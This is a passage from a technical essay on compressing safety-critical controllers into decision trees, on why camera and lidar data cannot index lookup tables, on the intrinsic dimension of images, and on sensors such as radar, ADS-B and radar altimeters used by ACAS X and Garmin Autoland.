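According to *Proper decision trees* (2025), finding the smallest tree is NP-hard, which means that no known method does it quickly for large problems. Most programs therefore build trees greedily. They start with all the states in one group, try every available test and keep the one that separates the actions best, then repeat this within each of the two new groups. Ashok and colleagues measure how mixed a group is by its entropy,

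$$-\sum_{u} p_u \log p_u$$

where p_u is the share of states in the group that have action u. The entropy is zero when every state in the group has the same action, and the program stops splitting there.

The tree has to fit its examples perfectly, because a safety proof for the table covers the tree only if every action the tree takes is one the table permits. In most machine learning, a perfect fit probably means that the tree has memorised noise.

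The size of the tree depends heavily on whether it must reproduce every setting the controller permits. The heating table permits two settings per state on average, and a tree that reproduces all of them needs 8,649 leaves. Ashok and colleagues reduced this to four by letting the program choose among the permitted settings. At each split, it gives every state whichever of its permitted settings is most common in the group. The table shows the same comparison for other controllers.

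| Controller | States in the table | Leaves, keeping all permitted actions | Leaves, choosing one while fitting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heating, ten rooms | 26,244 | 8,649 | 4 |
| Cruise control | 295,615 | 494 | 2 |
| Road traffic | 16,639,662 | 6,287 | 98 |
| Truck with trailer | 1,386,211 | 169,195 | 21,598 |
| Aircraft | 2,135,056 | 456,929 | no choice available |

The researchers also found a bug in the model behind the table after seeing that the small cruise control tree made the car brake when the car in front was far away.

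The aircraft controller has one action per state, and its tree has a leaf for every 4.7 states. Ashok and colleagues conclude that trees always beat tables, but they compare the number of leaves with the number of table rows, and a tree with fewer leaves than the table has rows can still take more memory. A table entry may take one or two bytes, since its place in the list identifies the state. A tree node has to store a variable, a threshold and the location of the next node, which takes perhaps eight bytes. On that estimate, the aircraft tree's 913,857 nodes take about 7 MB, while a plain table of the same actions takes 2 to 4 MB. A later version of the program, *dtControl 2.0* (2021), represented a controller with 704 states in 27 nodes but needed 373 nodes for another with only 241 states.

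A collision avoidance table has some of the same freedom, since its two best advisories often have almost the same cost. A designer could permit any advisory whose cost is within a small margin of the lowest and fit a tree to the permitted advisories. But the tree would store actions without costs, so it could handle only one intruder at a time, like the binary decision diagrams of Boniol and colleagues.

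### Copying a trained network with VIPER

Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, start from a trained neural network instead of a finished table, so they never need a grid. Their method, VIPER, goes through these steps:

1. Run the controller in simulation and record the states it visits. In the first round the network is in control, and in later rounds the latest tree is.
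2. Label each recorded state with the action that the network would take there, and add it to the records from earlier rounds.
3. Draw a training sample from the records, picking a state more often if a wrong action there would cost more.
4. Fit a new tree to the sample and return to step 1.
5. After the last round, keep the tree that performs best.
6. Verify that tree.

Step 1 runs the tree because a small mistake takes the tree into states that the network would never have reached. If the records held only the network's own states, the tree would have no examples to learn from for those states.

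The weight in step 3 is

$$w(s) = V(s) - \min_a Q(s,a)$$

where V(s) is the value of state s with the network in control and Q(s,a) the value of taking action a first. In the game Pong, a wrong move while the ball is far away might cost 0.01 points, and a wrong move as the ball reaches the paddle a whole point. The second state would then turn up 100 times as often in the sample. Bastani and colleagues prove that a tree's shortfall over T steps grows in proportion to T if the tree is accurate in such critical states. The corresponding guarantee for the unweighted method, DAgger, allows it to grow with T².

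For Atari Pong, the network received images, while the researchers gave the tree features they had chosen by hand. They describe these as seven numbers but list eight: two position coordinates and two velocities for the ball, plus the position, velocity, acceleration and jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes) of the player's paddle. After 80 rounds, the tree had 769 nodes, 385 of them leaves, and won every game 21–0, as the network did. A tree with 64 leaves already scored 20, so the last point took about six times as many leaves. A grid with 20 values for each of the eight numbers would have 25.6 billion points.

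With unweighted sampling, a perfect tree took 3,984 leaves, ten times as many as with weighted sampling. The advantage of weighted sampling may depend on the set-up. In *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning*, Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2024) found that trees of equal size played Pong about equally well with either kind of sampling. They suggest that the results may disagree because they used a different kind of test or because they limited the number of leaves instead of the depth.

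### Verifying the tree

Verification time depends on the number of leaves. Bastani and colleagues calculated how far a state can shift before the action changes. For each leaf with a different action, they solved a small optimisation problem to find the nearest state that ends in that leaf. This took under 3 seconds per state for the tree with 385 leaves and 36 to 40 seconds for the tree with 3,984. For a neural network with the same inputs, the verification program Reluplex took between 12 and 649 seconds on four states and had not finished the fifth after an hour.

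They also verified whole games of a simplified Pong with five state variables and a wall in place of the opponent. The 16-leaf tree had a perfect score in simulation, but the verifier found a losing game in which the ball starts near the edge of the screen and the paddle swings back and forth and may miss it. The network did not lose that game, so the mistake came from the copying. They added one test at the top of the tree, and the verifier then proved that the tree never loses. Each run took less than five seconds.

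The other results are more limited. For balancing a pole on a cart, a tree with two leaves earned the maximum score, but the proof covers only the first ten time steps and uses a linear approximation of the physics. For a simulated running robot, the tree needed 4,879 leaves and earned a reward of 4,014, compared with 4,189 for the network. Bastani and colleagues give no proof for this tree.

### Where the number of leaves explodes

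Some rules require a large tree. One example is a stairwell lamp with a switch on each of d floors, where flipping any switch turns the lamp on or off. The lamp is on when an odd number of switches are up, a rule called *parity*. A leaf that leaves even one switch untested contains equally many "on" and "off" states, so its output is wrong for half of them. Every path to a leaf must therefore test all d switches, and the tree needs 2ᵈ leaves.

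Enlarging the tree helps little until it has a large fraction of the 2ᵈ possible leaves. *The Role of Depth, Width, and Tree Size in Expressiveness of Deep Forest* (Lyu, Wu and colleagues, 2024) proves that a tree with L leaves, asked whether an odd or even number of d switches are on, gets at least (2ᵈ − L)/2 of the inputs wrong. With 20 switches, a tree with 10,000 leaves is wrong on at least 49.5% of them, hardly better than guessing. The paper also shows that a chain of small trees, each passing its answer to the next, solves the same problem with at most 400 parameters, because each tree only has to track whether the count so far is odd or even.

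Many controllers depend on sums, though few depend on parity. In collision avoidance, for example, the altitude difference at closest approach is the present difference plus the change due to the climb rates. Suppose a controller must act when the sum of d variables reaches a threshold, and each variable has k grid values. Each leaf of an ordinary tree covers a box, defined by a range for each variable, and gives one action. If a box contains two different points on the threshold, it also contains the point that takes the smaller value of each variable. That point's sum is below the threshold, so one leaf cannot give the right action for all three. Every point on the threshold therefore needs its own leaf, and by the same argument with the larger values, so does every point one step below it. There are roughly kᵈ⁻¹ points of each kind.

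With six variables that run from 0 to 9 and a threshold of 27, this argument gives at least 109,999 leaves, more than a tenth of the million points in the whole grid. Fitting a tree from examples has a related difficulty. *A cautionary tale on fitting decision trees to data from additive models* (Tan, Agarwal and Yu, 2022) proves lower bounds on the error of trees when the target is a sum of separate contributions.

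Testing a weighted sum of variables instead of a single variable removes the problem. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) calls tests on a weighted sum *oblique* and tests on a single variable *axis-aligned*. A tree with one oblique test, "is the sum at least 27?", needs two leaves. But a program cannot try every possible weighting, so it has to search by rules of thumb. Oblique tests cut the exact heating tree from 8,649 leaves to 67, but the aircraft tree only from 456,929 to 407,523.

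Kohler and colleagues restrict oblique tests to the difference between two inputs, such as the ball's height minus the paddle's. On Atari games, trees with these tests succeeded, while no axis-aligned tree came close to the performance of the network it was copying, even with many nodes.

### Trees on raw images

Image classification benchmarks give some idea of how well a tree could work directly from pixels, though naming an object is a different task from choosing an action. With the default settings of scikit-learn, a widely used machine learning library, a single tree recognises roughly 88% of the handwritten digits in MNIST. A *random forest* of 100 trees, which takes a vote among them, gets about 97%. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs of animals and vehicles, accuracy drops to roughly 27% for the single tree and 47% for the forest.

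Convolutional networks do much better. They apply the same small filters at every position in the image, so they can find an edge or a wheel wherever it appears. Ivan (2019), in *Convolutional Neural Networks on Randomized Data*, tested how much they depend on the arrangement of the pixels by shuffling the pixels in the same way for every image. Ivan compared convolutional networks with a fully connected network, which has no built-in information about which pixels are neighbours.

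| Benchmark | Convolutional, original | Convolutional, shuffled | Fully connected, original | Fully connected, shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 99.5% | 98.2% | 98.7% | 98.6% |
| Fashion-MNIST clothing | 94.3% | 89.6% | 91.0% | 90.9% |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 88.9% | 57.3% | 59.3% | 59.3% |

Shuffling the pixels of every image in the same way has no effect on a tree or a forest. The fitting program examines each pixel separately, so after the shuffle it builds the same tree with different pixel numbers, apart from how it breaks ties. The tree therefore makes no use of the pixels' arrangement, which raised the convolutional network's accuracy on CIFAR-10 by about 30 percentage points.

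The deeper problem is that a test on one pixel has almost no stable meaning. "Is the intruder more than 600 feet below?" separates the same situations every time. "Is pixel 4,017 brighter than 120?" may separate a pedestrian from the road in one frame but not in the next, when the pedestrian has moved ten pixels or a cloud has covered the sun. MNIST is easier because the digits are centred on a plain background, so a dark pixel in the middle is evidence against a zero. In CIFAR-10 the objects appear anywhere, against any background. A tree would have to test many pixels together for each position and lighting condition, and the number of leaves would grow as it does for parity.

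Oblique tests, which here use differences between pairs of inputs, do not solve the problem either. Kohler and colleagues ran out of memory on games with up to 200 inputs, because the number of differences grows with the square of the number of inputs. For the game Seaquest, they cut 172 inputs to 54 by dropping those that never change, which reduced the number of differences from 14,706 to 1,431. An Atari agent that learns from images usually receives four frames of 84 × 84 pixels, or 28,224 inputs with 398 million differences. The difference between two pixels is also little more meaningful than a single pixel.

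### Putting a feature extractor before the tree

Fitting a tree does work if the image is first converted into a few meaningful numbers. For Atari games, *OCAtari* (Delfosse, Blüml et al., 2023) gets these numbers by reading the positions of objects from the game's memory. In the eight games tested, networks trained on these positions did at least as well as networks trained on images, so the positions contain most of the information a player needs.

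Kohler and colleagues fitted their trees to the same positions. Trees with at most 64 nodes, or about 32 leaves, matched or beat the networks they copied on six of eight games. None did so on Tennis or on two simulated walking and hopping robots. Kohler and colleagues improved the result on Tennis by fitting a separate tree for each side of the net and adding a test to choose between them.

A decision tree can learn a bad rule even from good features. One Pong tree used the height of the opponent's paddle instead of the height of the ball in one of its six tests, because the two are 99.9% correlated in ordinary play. The tree plays badly if the opponent stops moving after returning the ball. Replacing that one input with the ball's height made the tree play well against both the ordinary opponent and the one that stops, without retraining.

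No camera comes with a memory to read positions from, and learned detectors do worse. Delfosse and colleagues scored detection on seven games by F1, a measure that counts both missed and false detections. Reading the memory gave an average of 93.9%, against 31.5% and 77.3% for two learned detectors. Grandien, Delfosse and Kersting (2024), in *Interpretable end-to-end Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning agents*, measured what this costs in play. They trained a detector on game images, trained a network on its output, and then converted the network into a list of if-then rules that vote on the action, a close relative of a tree. Their best scores for the game Boxing were:

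| Input | Network | Rules |
|---|---|---|
| True object positions | 97.0 | 91.2 |
| Positions from the learned detector | 65.0 | 51.8 |
| Images | 90.3 | – |

With the true positions, the rules scored about 6 points lower than the network. Using detected positions lowered the rules' score by about another 39 points. In Pong, the best rules scored 14.4 with the detector, close to the 16.4 of a network trained on images, but the other three versions all lost on average.

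All of these systems still need a person to decide which objects and quantities count. *Towards Automated Semantic Interpretability in Reinforcement Learning via Vision-Language Models* (2025) describes iTRACE, which hands that job to a vision-language model, a model that takes both images and text. The procedure has four stages:

1. The model receives a description of the task and some example images, and lists the features that matter. It chose 7 numbers for a skiing game, 6 for a grid world and 11 for a simulated highway. The highway features include the agent's position and speed, and the position and speed of the vehicle ahead.
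2. A second model writes a program that calculates these features from an image that segmentation software has already divided into regions.
3. A small convolutional network learns to imitate the program. In the skiing game it ran about 20,000 times faster, and training the controller with the program itself would have taken weeks.
4. Reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error with a reward, fits a tree to the features.

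The tree tests one feature at a time, but its leaves hold short formulas that give a probability for each action, so counting its leaves underestimates its complexity. In all three environments, iTRACE beat an ordinary network given the same features and performed almost as well as a convolutional network trained on the images.

The feature extractor is the weak part. The developers asked for 50 versions of each program and kept the one whose output matched the most others. For the skiing game, 72% of the versions agreed. For the grid world and the highway, only two of the 50 (4%) did, which the developers attribute mainly to versions scaling distances differently. They also tested the small networks only against the output of the chosen program, so a network that reproduced an error in the program would count as correct.

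Most of the networks' errors on this test were small. The one large error was on the highway and, judging by the order of the feature list, was in the position of the vehicle ahead in the same lane. A proof about the tree would take the networks' value for that position as given.

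## Why camera and lidar data cannot index a table

The weak part of iTRACE was the software that turned pictures into features, so a designer may want to leave it out and index the table by the picture itself. The size formula then has one factor for every pixel. *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (2024) describes a research system that steers a taxiing aircraft using greyscale pictures of 8 × 16 pixels, shrunk from 200 × 360 colour pictures. Each of the 128 pixels has 256 brightness levels, so there are 256¹²⁸ = 2¹⁰²⁴ possible pictures, or about 10³⁰⁸. If the pixels could only be black or white, there would still be 2¹²⁸, or about 3.4 × 10³⁸.

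Sensors on cars deliver far more data. *DrivIng* (2026) is a dataset from a car with six colour cameras, each with 1920 × 1080 pixels and three colour values per pixel. According to *CrossLiDAR* (2026), the lidar used for another driving dataset, nuScenes, scans the surroundings 20 times a second and measures up to 1.4 million points a second, so one scan holds up to 70,000 points. The table below counts only each lidar point's distance, up to 70 metres in steps of 10 centimetres.

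| Input | Numbers per step | Possible inputs |
|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu state, on its grid | 7 | 1.2 × 10⁸ |
| 8 × 16 picture, black or white | 128 | 3.4 × 10³⁸ |
| 8 × 16 picture, 256 grey levels | 128 | about 10³⁰⁸ |
| One lidar scan, distances only | 70,000 | about 10^199,000 |
| 200 × 360 colour picture | 216,000 | about 10^520,000 |
| 1920 × 1080 colour frame | 6,220,800 | about 10^15,000,000 |

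### Storing and filling the table

At one byte per entry, the table for black-and-white pictures of 8 × 16 pixels would need 1.7 × 10²⁵ hard drives of 20 terabytes each. A computer writing a billion billion entries a second would take 11 trillion years to fill it. Even the 180,000-fold reduction achieved for ACAS Xu would only shrink the table for greyscale pictures of that size from about 10³⁰⁸ entries to about 10³⁰³.

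Nearly all of these pictures are random speckle that no camera will ever produce. A table that stored only the pictures that do occur would have to be built from recorded data, and recordings cover very little of the black-and-white table. The nuScenes dataset contains 1.4 million camera images. Even if no two of them fell into the same cell, they would reach about 4 in 10³³ cells. A million cars with six cameras each, recording 20 frames a second for a century, would reach one cell in 10²¹.

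The next picture almost never falls into a cell that already has an entry, even when nothing moves, and this matters more than those fractions. Suppose the camera is still, and sensor noise leaves each of the 128 greyscale pixels at its previous level with probability one half, independently of the others. The chance that the whole picture repeats is then 2⁻¹²⁸, or about 3 in 10³⁹.

ACAS X avoids this problem because its entries come from equations for how aircraft move rather than from recordings. No comparable equations describe how one camera frame turns into the next.

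### One state in many cells

ACAS X uses neighbouring entries to fill in values between grid points, but a designer cannot fill in missing entries for pictures this way, because closeness in pixel values has little to do with closeness in state. If a passing cloud darkens an 8 × 16 picture by one level, all 128 inputs change and the picture falls in a different cell. A bump that tilts the camera by one pixel changes the inputs along every edge in the scene. Neither event changes the distance to the obstacle, so the right action stays the same.

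A slight change in light can alter a full camera frame more than removing a pedestrian does. The usual distance between two pictures is the square root of the sum of the squared differences between their pixel values. If a pedestrian fills 20 × 50 pixels and differs from the road behind by 100 levels in each colour, removing the pedestrian changes 3,000 numbers by 100 each, a distance of 100 × √3,000, or about 5,500. A cloud that darkens the whole frame by three levels, which few people would notice, changes 6,220,800 numbers by three each, a distance of 3 × √6,220,800, or about 7,500. The nearest stored picture may therefore be an empty road in the same light, even if the table also holds the pedestrian in slightly different light.

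Subtracting the average brightness from every picture would fix this case, but not shadows, headlights or a wet road, which change some parts of the picture more than others.

### When all distances are nearly equal

Distance also becomes less useful for comparing inputs as the number of dimensions grows. Two random points in a D-dimensional cube with sides of length 1 are about √(D/6) apart, because each coordinate contributes a squared difference that averages 1/6. The typical deviation from this distance is about 0.24 and hardly changes as D grows. With six coordinates, the deviation is about a quarter of the distance. With millions, it is negligible, so random points are all about equally far from one another.

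The effect on a nearest-entry lookup is easiest to see with 1.4 million stored points, as many as nuScenes has images:

| Numbers per input | Average distance to a stored point | Distance to the nearest one |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.97 | about 0.07 |
| 128 | 4.6 | about 3.5 |
| 6,220,800 | 1,018 | about 1,017 |

When the input is six numbers, the nearest table entry is about 14 times closer than an average one, so that entry probably describes a similar situation. If the input is instead as many random numbers as a camera frame contains, the nearest entry is only 0.1% closer than average, and its action is hardly a better guess than that of an entry picked at random.

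This calculation assumes that every number varies independently. Neighbouring pixels usually have similar values, so distances between real pictures differ much more than the last row suggests.

### Lidar scans have no fixed length or order

Lidar data is also hard to use because every input of a table must have a fixed meaning, such as "own speed" in the fourth place, while the number of lidar points changes from scan to scan. A pulse returns no point if it goes into the sky or hits something too dark or too far away. If the software simply lists the points it gets, one lost pulse moves every later point up a place.

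The order of the points in the list also carries no information about the scene, but a table would treat each order as a separate input. A scan of 70,000 points can be listed in 70,000! different orders, or about 10^309,000.

Engineers can put lidar points in a fixed order by storing them as a range image, in which each row belongs to one laser beam and each column to one direction, with a special value where no pulse came back. But if the car turns by the width of one column, the whole image shifts sideways. Alternatively, the software can divide the space around the car into blocks and record only whether each block contains a point. The order of the points then no longer matters, but even a coarse grid of 100 × 100 × 4 one-metre blocks has 2^40,000 possible patterns, or about 10^12,000.

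### Pictures of a scene depend on few quantities

One could object that these counts are irrelevant because the pictures a camera actually takes depend on only a few physical quantities. *Which Spatial Partition Trees are Adaptive to Intrinsic Dimension?* (Verma, Kpotufe and Dasgupta, 2012) gives the example of pictures of a rotating teapot. Each picture has 30 × 50 pixels, or 1,500 numbers, but only the teapot's angle varies. The pictures therefore lie along a closed curve in a space of 1,500 dimensions, and a table would only have to cover that curve. The number of quantities that vary, here one, is called the *intrinsic dimension* of the data.

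In simulated tasks, neural networks can generate camera images from a small number of variables. *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (2021) describes a network that produces small, realistic runway images from the aircraft's position and heading and a few extra numbers. In *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) trained a network to generate the camera view in a taxiing task and an emergency braking task from the state and a few physical quantities such as lighting. It reproduced unseen frames more accurately than earlier networks with up to 130 times as many parameters.

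For photographs of the real world, nobody knows the intrinsic dimension, and researchers have to estimate it. One common method counts neighbours. If doubling the radius around a picture takes in eight times as many other pictures, the data is locally three-dimensional, since 2³ = 8. A refined version uses the distances r₁ to r_k from a picture to its k nearest neighbours, in order of distance:

$$\text{estimate} = \frac{k-1}{\ln(r_k/r_1) + \ln(r_k/r_2) + \dots + \ln(r_k/r_{k-1})}$$

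When all neighbours are almost equally far away, the ratios are close to 1, their logarithms are close to 0 and the estimate is large.

Pope, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning*, applied this formula to standard image datasets. They estimated an intrinsic dimension of 7 to 13 for the handwritten digits of MNIST, 13 to 26 for CIFAR-10, and 26 to 43 for ImageNet, whose photographs contain 150,528 numbers each. To check the method, they generated pictures of dogs with a network that had only ten adjustable inputs, and the estimates were around 10.

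Later work suggests that these figures are too low. Kamkari, Ross and colleagues (*A Geometric View of Data Complexity*, 2024) estimated about 130 dimensions for MNIST using a diffusion model, a generative network that learns to remove noise from pictures. They found that neighbour-based methods underestimate the dimension of complex data, though their own estimates for pictures vary with the network's design. Osada (*Local Hessian Spectral Filtering for Robust Intrinsic Dimension Estimation*, 2026) tested two neighbour-based methods on artificial data with a known dimension of 900, and both were wrong by more than 800.

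Differences in overall strength, such as contrast, can also distort estimates of intrinsic dimension. In *Interpretable intrinsic dimension estimation through componentwise calibration of distance and angle*, Huang, Chen and Chung (2026) varied the strength of artificial data with 70 dimensions. A standard method estimated 22.8 dimensions, and a version that corrects for the effect estimated 66.7.

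Methods for estimating intrinsic dimension disagree even on simple pictures. *A Survey and Comparative Evaluation of Intrinsic Dimension Estimators* (2025) compares eight of them on 698 pictures of a sculpted face, in which only the lighting and two camera angles vary. The estimates range from 3.5 to 25.7. For the handwritten digit 1, they range from 8 to 85. *Intrinsic Dimension Estimation for Radio Galaxy Zoo using Diffusion Models* (2025) gives 66 for the same digit and 152 for the digit 9. All these estimates are far below the number of pixels, but most are well above the five to seven variables that a table can handle.

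### Methods that adapt to the intrinsic dimension

Low intrinsic dimension helps only if the controller can make use of it without knowing which quantities vary. Some methods provably can. In *nearest-neighbour regression*, the program finds the k stored examples closest to a new input and averages their values. Two kinds of error compete. Averaging over more examples reduces the noise, whose variance falls as 1/k. It also brings in examples from farther away, at a distance of about (k/n)^(1/d) if there are n examples of intrinsic dimension d. Kpotufe (2011), in *k-NN Regression Adapts to Local Intrinsic Dimension*, proved that with a good choice of k the squared error shrinks at nearly the rate

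$$n^{-2/(2+d)}$$

The number of pixels does not appear in this rate. Kpotufe also gives a procedure for choosing k that does not require knowing d, and d can vary between regions of the data.

For trees, the result depends on the kind of test. Verma and colleagues examine random projection trees, in which each test compares a randomly weighted sum of all the inputs with a threshold. Earlier work had proved that the spread of the data within a branch of such a tree halves after a number of levels proportional to the data's intrinsic dimension d, however many inputs there are. Trees that test one input at a time have no such guarantee, and on some data sets of low intrinsic dimension they need D levels to halve the spread, where D is the number of inputs. A tree with D full levels has 2ᴰ leaves.

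That is a worst case, and ordinary trees can do better. On an artificial one-dimensional curve in up to 80 dimensions, one kind of single-input tree adapted about as well as the others after roughly seven levels, but another kind did not. Verma and colleagues also used trees to predict the teapot's angle from raw pixels, and got the best results from trees that split the pictures along the direction in which they vary most, or into two clusters.

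Neural networks also adapt to intrinsic dimension, and *Training Neural Networks to be Locally Adaptive* (2026) treats this as an established result. Pope and colleagues tested it with generated images. Networks needed more examples when the intrinsic dimension rose from 16 to 128, but enlarging the images from 16 × 16 to 256 × 256 pixels barely changed the number needed.

### How many pictures the table would need

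The teapot is a real success for the objection, since a tree without any hand-made features can find the one number that matters. Whether this carries over to a street depends on how fast the required number of pictures grows. Kpotufe also proved that no method can beat the rate above if all it knows is that similar inputs have similar outputs. Ignoring constants, a typical error of ε takes about

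$$n \approx \left(\frac{1}{\varepsilon}\right)^{2+d}$$

examples. For an error of 10% of the range, that means 10^(2+d):

| Pictures | Intrinsic dimension | Examples for a 10% error |
|---|---|---|
| Rotating teapot | 1 | 10³ |
| Sculpted face | 3 | 10⁵ |
| MNIST, from neighbour distances | 7–13 | 10⁹ to 10¹⁵ |
| CIFAR-10, from neighbour distances | 13–26 | 10¹⁵ to 10²⁸ |
| ImageNet, from neighbour distances | 26–43 | 10²⁸ to 10⁴⁵ |
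| MNIST, from a diffusion model | about 130 | 10¹³² |

By this formula, the 1.4 million images in nuScenes would be enough for about four dimensions. The curse of dimensionality still applies, but it depends on d instead of the number of pixels. At 26 dimensions, halving the error takes 268 million times as many images.

The formula describes the worst case, and real tasks can be much easier. The random forest in the previous section did well on MNIST after training on 60,000 examples, far fewer than 10⁹, but it got more than half of the CIFAR-10 pictures wrong. Networks do far better on the same pictures, even though the lower bound applies to them too. A forest can exploit low dimension as well as a network can, so networks must also be exploiting something else. Part of it is the arrangement of the pixels, which Ivan's shuffling destroyed.

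### Weather, texture and other nuisances

A controller doesn't need most of what varies in a picture. Akinwande and colleagues describe a camera as a function

$$o = h(s, \xi)$$

where o is the observation, s the state and ξ everything else that affects the picture, such as lighting and weather. The intrinsic dimension of the pictures counts the quantities in both s and ξ, but the right action depends only on s.

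Suppose the state has six variables and the surroundings have 20 more, including the height of the sun, the wetness of the road and the colour of the pedestrian's coat. With ten values for each variable, a table over the state has a million grid points, and a table over all 26 variables has 10²⁶. The larger table would store the same action 10²⁰ times for every state. A real street probably has more than 20 such variables. The networks of Akinwande and colleagues can use just a few quantities because they learn from a simulator, where someone chose what would vary.

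Estimates of dimension also tend to rise where driving gets difficult. When Osada sorted pictures by estimated dimension, those with plain backgrounds and single objects ranked low, and those with clutter and fine texture ranked high. A crowded crossing would therefore need more stored examples than an empty motorway.

Sensor noise adds to the problem. Verma and colleagues point out that low-dimensional structure is visible only at the right scale. In very small neighbourhoods, noise dominates and the data seems to fill the whole space, while in large ones the curvature of the set seems to add dimensions. They estimated 3 or 4 dimensions for the teapot, rather than 1. A finer table, which would normally be more accurate, would start to store the noise.

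### The missing map from pixels to state

Even with enough pictures, knowing that the intrinsic dimension is low doesn't identify the few coordinates that describe them. In a row of 16 pixels where one is white and the rest are black, only the white pixel's position varies, so the intrinsic dimension is one. But any two different pictures are equally far apart, whether the white pixel has moved one column or twelve, so the distance between them doesn't show how far it has moved. A tree that tests single pixels has to find the 16 positions one by one.

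A short formula solves the problem. If xᵢ is the brightness of column i, then

$$\text{position} = \frac{\sum_i i\,x_i}{\sum_i x_i}$$

gives the column of the dot. It turns 16 pixels into one number, and a table with 16 entries can do the rest. But the formula works only because the dot is the only bright thing in the picture. Add a street lamp in column 12, and a dot in column 4 appears to be in column 8. The designer could add a rule that ignores lamps, then others for reflections, headlights and white coats, and would never reach the end of the list.

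The same gap affects the safety argument. A designer can check every cell of a state table and find the ones without a reliable entry. There is no complete list of possible street images to check, so nobody can tell which ones are missing from the recordings.

For aircraft with transponders, TCAS computes the state from observations with simple arithmetic. For cameras, Akinwande and colleagues note that even the map from state to image has no closed-form description. Nobody has written down the map from pixels to state for natural scenes either. A network can learn to approximate it from images labeled with the true state. The network then reduces the millions of numbers in a frame to the five to seven that the table was built for, but these estimates contain the network's errors.

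## Using sensors that measure the state directly

Before training a network to estimate a distance from a picture, a designer should check whether another instrument can measure it. A radar altimeter, for example, times a radio echo from the ground and outputs one number, the height. A satellite receiver outputs position and speed. These numbers can be used directly as inputs to a lookup table. They contain errors too, but an error in height is a distance, so engineers can compare the instrument with a more accurate one and state how large its errors get.

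These sensors differ mainly in whether they depend on equipment carried by the object they measure. *Cooperative* sensing relies on such equipment, for example an airliner's transponder, while *non-cooperative* sensing, such as radar, works on anything that returns an echo.

### Aircraft that report their own position

TCAS gets its state from transponder replies, and some of the values are more accurate than others. Katz and colleagues explain that altitude arrives in rounded steps. Bearing is harder to measure because the antenna derives it from small differences in signal strength and phase. Bearing errors also last from one reply to the next, so averaging a few replies does not remove them.

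Most aircraft now also use ADS-B (Automatic Dependent Surveillance–Broadcast) to transmit the position they get from satellites, and a receiver only has to subtract its own position to get distance and bearing. But the messages are unencrypted, so anyone can transmit a false one. ACAS X therefore checks ADS-B positions by interrogating the other aircraft's transponder.

Sagetech Avionics' *Airborne Omni-Directional Surveillance* describes 2025 tests of this check that used a drone, a Cessna and a prototype of ACAS Xr, the version of ACAS X for helicopters and some drones. The engineers added a known offset to the position that the Cessna reported. In one encounter, the system accepted the position when it was 500 feet off and rejected it at 1,750 feet. The drone's single antenna received equally from all directions, so the system could use a reply's timing to measure distance but could not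 tell which direction the reply came from. A false position at the right distance in the wrong direction would therefore be much harder to catch.

### Radar flight tests in North Dakota

Some gliders and ultralights carry no transponder, so an uncrewed aircraft with ACAS Xr must have at least one non-cooperative source, such as radar or a camera. Sagetech Avionics' *Hybrid Onboard and Ground-Based Sensor Integration of ACAS Xr DAA* reports on three test events between April and July 2025, with 270 staged encounters between the company's prototype and light aircraft. The first two events used the DeTect ground radar. The third used the Vantis network's ground radar and a small EchoFlight radar on the test aircraft. Radio reports from the intruder served as the benchmark.

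| Source of the intruder's position | Share of time with a track | Altitude | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radio reports | typically 100% | yes | benchmark |
| DeTect ground radar | 29–100%, average about 75% | none | over 3 seconds |
| Vantis ground radar | 34–100% | none | 0.5–0.7 seconds on average |
| EchoFlight onboard radar | usually only within one nautical mile | spread over about 2,000 feet | – |

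The standard for ground radars requires them to track an intruder for at least 95% of the time it is in the protected area. The DeTect radar fell far short of this, and the Vantis radar met it in only six of 34 runs.

The missing altitude is a bigger problem, because both the vertical and the horizontal table of ACAS X depend on it. The engineers supplemented the DeTect radar's data with altitude from the intruder's own ADS-B reports. This was possible because the intruder's transponder stayed on, while a filter hid its reports from ACAS Xr to imitate an aircraft without one. A real glider without a transponder would have supplied no altitude. The first two events therefore show how ACAS Xr performs with a radar that measures altitude, which the DeTect radar did not.

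The DeTect radar's delay came from processing the data and sending it up to the aircraft. If a drone and a light aircraft approach each other at 150 knots, they cover about 760 feet in three seconds, which is more than the 500 feet that counts as a near-collision. Software can project a track forward to make up for a known delay, but it will miss a turn that began in those three seconds.

The radar also did not output accuracy figures, which ACAS Xr needs because it averages costs over several candidate states. The engineers had to create these figures themselves. If the figures are too optimistic, the candidate states lie too close together and the system picks an advisory with more confidence than the radar's accuracy justifies.

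An onboard radar needs no data link, but it has to detect the intruder early enough. Dolph, Minwalla and colleagues, in *Detection and Tracking of Aircraft in the Far-Field*, cite a Canadian recommendation that drones get a warning 2t + 15 seconds before the closest approach, where t is the time the evasive manoeuvre takes. At 150 knots, an intruder one nautical mile away arrives in 24 seconds, which allows a manoeuvre of up to 4.5 seconds. A ten-second manoeuvre would need 35 seconds of warning, so the radar would have to detect the intruder about 1.5 nautical miles away.

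The EchoFlight radar also produced many false tracks, partly from ground clutter, and its data was usually useless for choosing advisories. It performed better after the engineers retuned it and flew higher, and after wildfire smoke had thinned.

Sagetech Avionics concludes that the radar tracks did not meet the requirements but were usually good enough for meaningful advisories. Some advisories were confusing, such as a left turn that became a right turn near the closest approach. The radars probably did not cause this, since the same reversals appeared in the company's tests with radio reports. The company did not calculate the rate of false tracks, which the standard limits, so the tests do not show how often a pilot would get an advisory about an aircraft that isn't there.

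### Landing by satellite and radar altimeter

Pilots land mostly by sight, but Garmin's Autoland lands an aeroplane without a camera. It is an emergency system for light aircraft whose pilot can no longer fly. A passenger presses a button, or the system switches itself on. It then picks an airport, flies there, lands and brakes to a stop. It is not a lookup table, but like one it works from a short list of numbers:

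- Satellite position guides the approach and keeps the aeroplane on the centreline while it brakes.
- A radar altimeter gives the height for the last moments before touchdown.
- Stored databases hold the airports, runways, terrain and obstacles.
- Weather reports arrive by datalink.
- Instruments on board supply the remaining fuel and the outside temperature.

Garmin (2023) lists weather, fuel, runway surface and length, terrain and obstacles among the factors Autoland uses to choose an airport. According to the FAA's *Emergency Autoland Overview*, the system selects only airports with a published satellite approach. If the aeroplane loses the satellite signal, it flies straight on and does not try to land until the signal returns.

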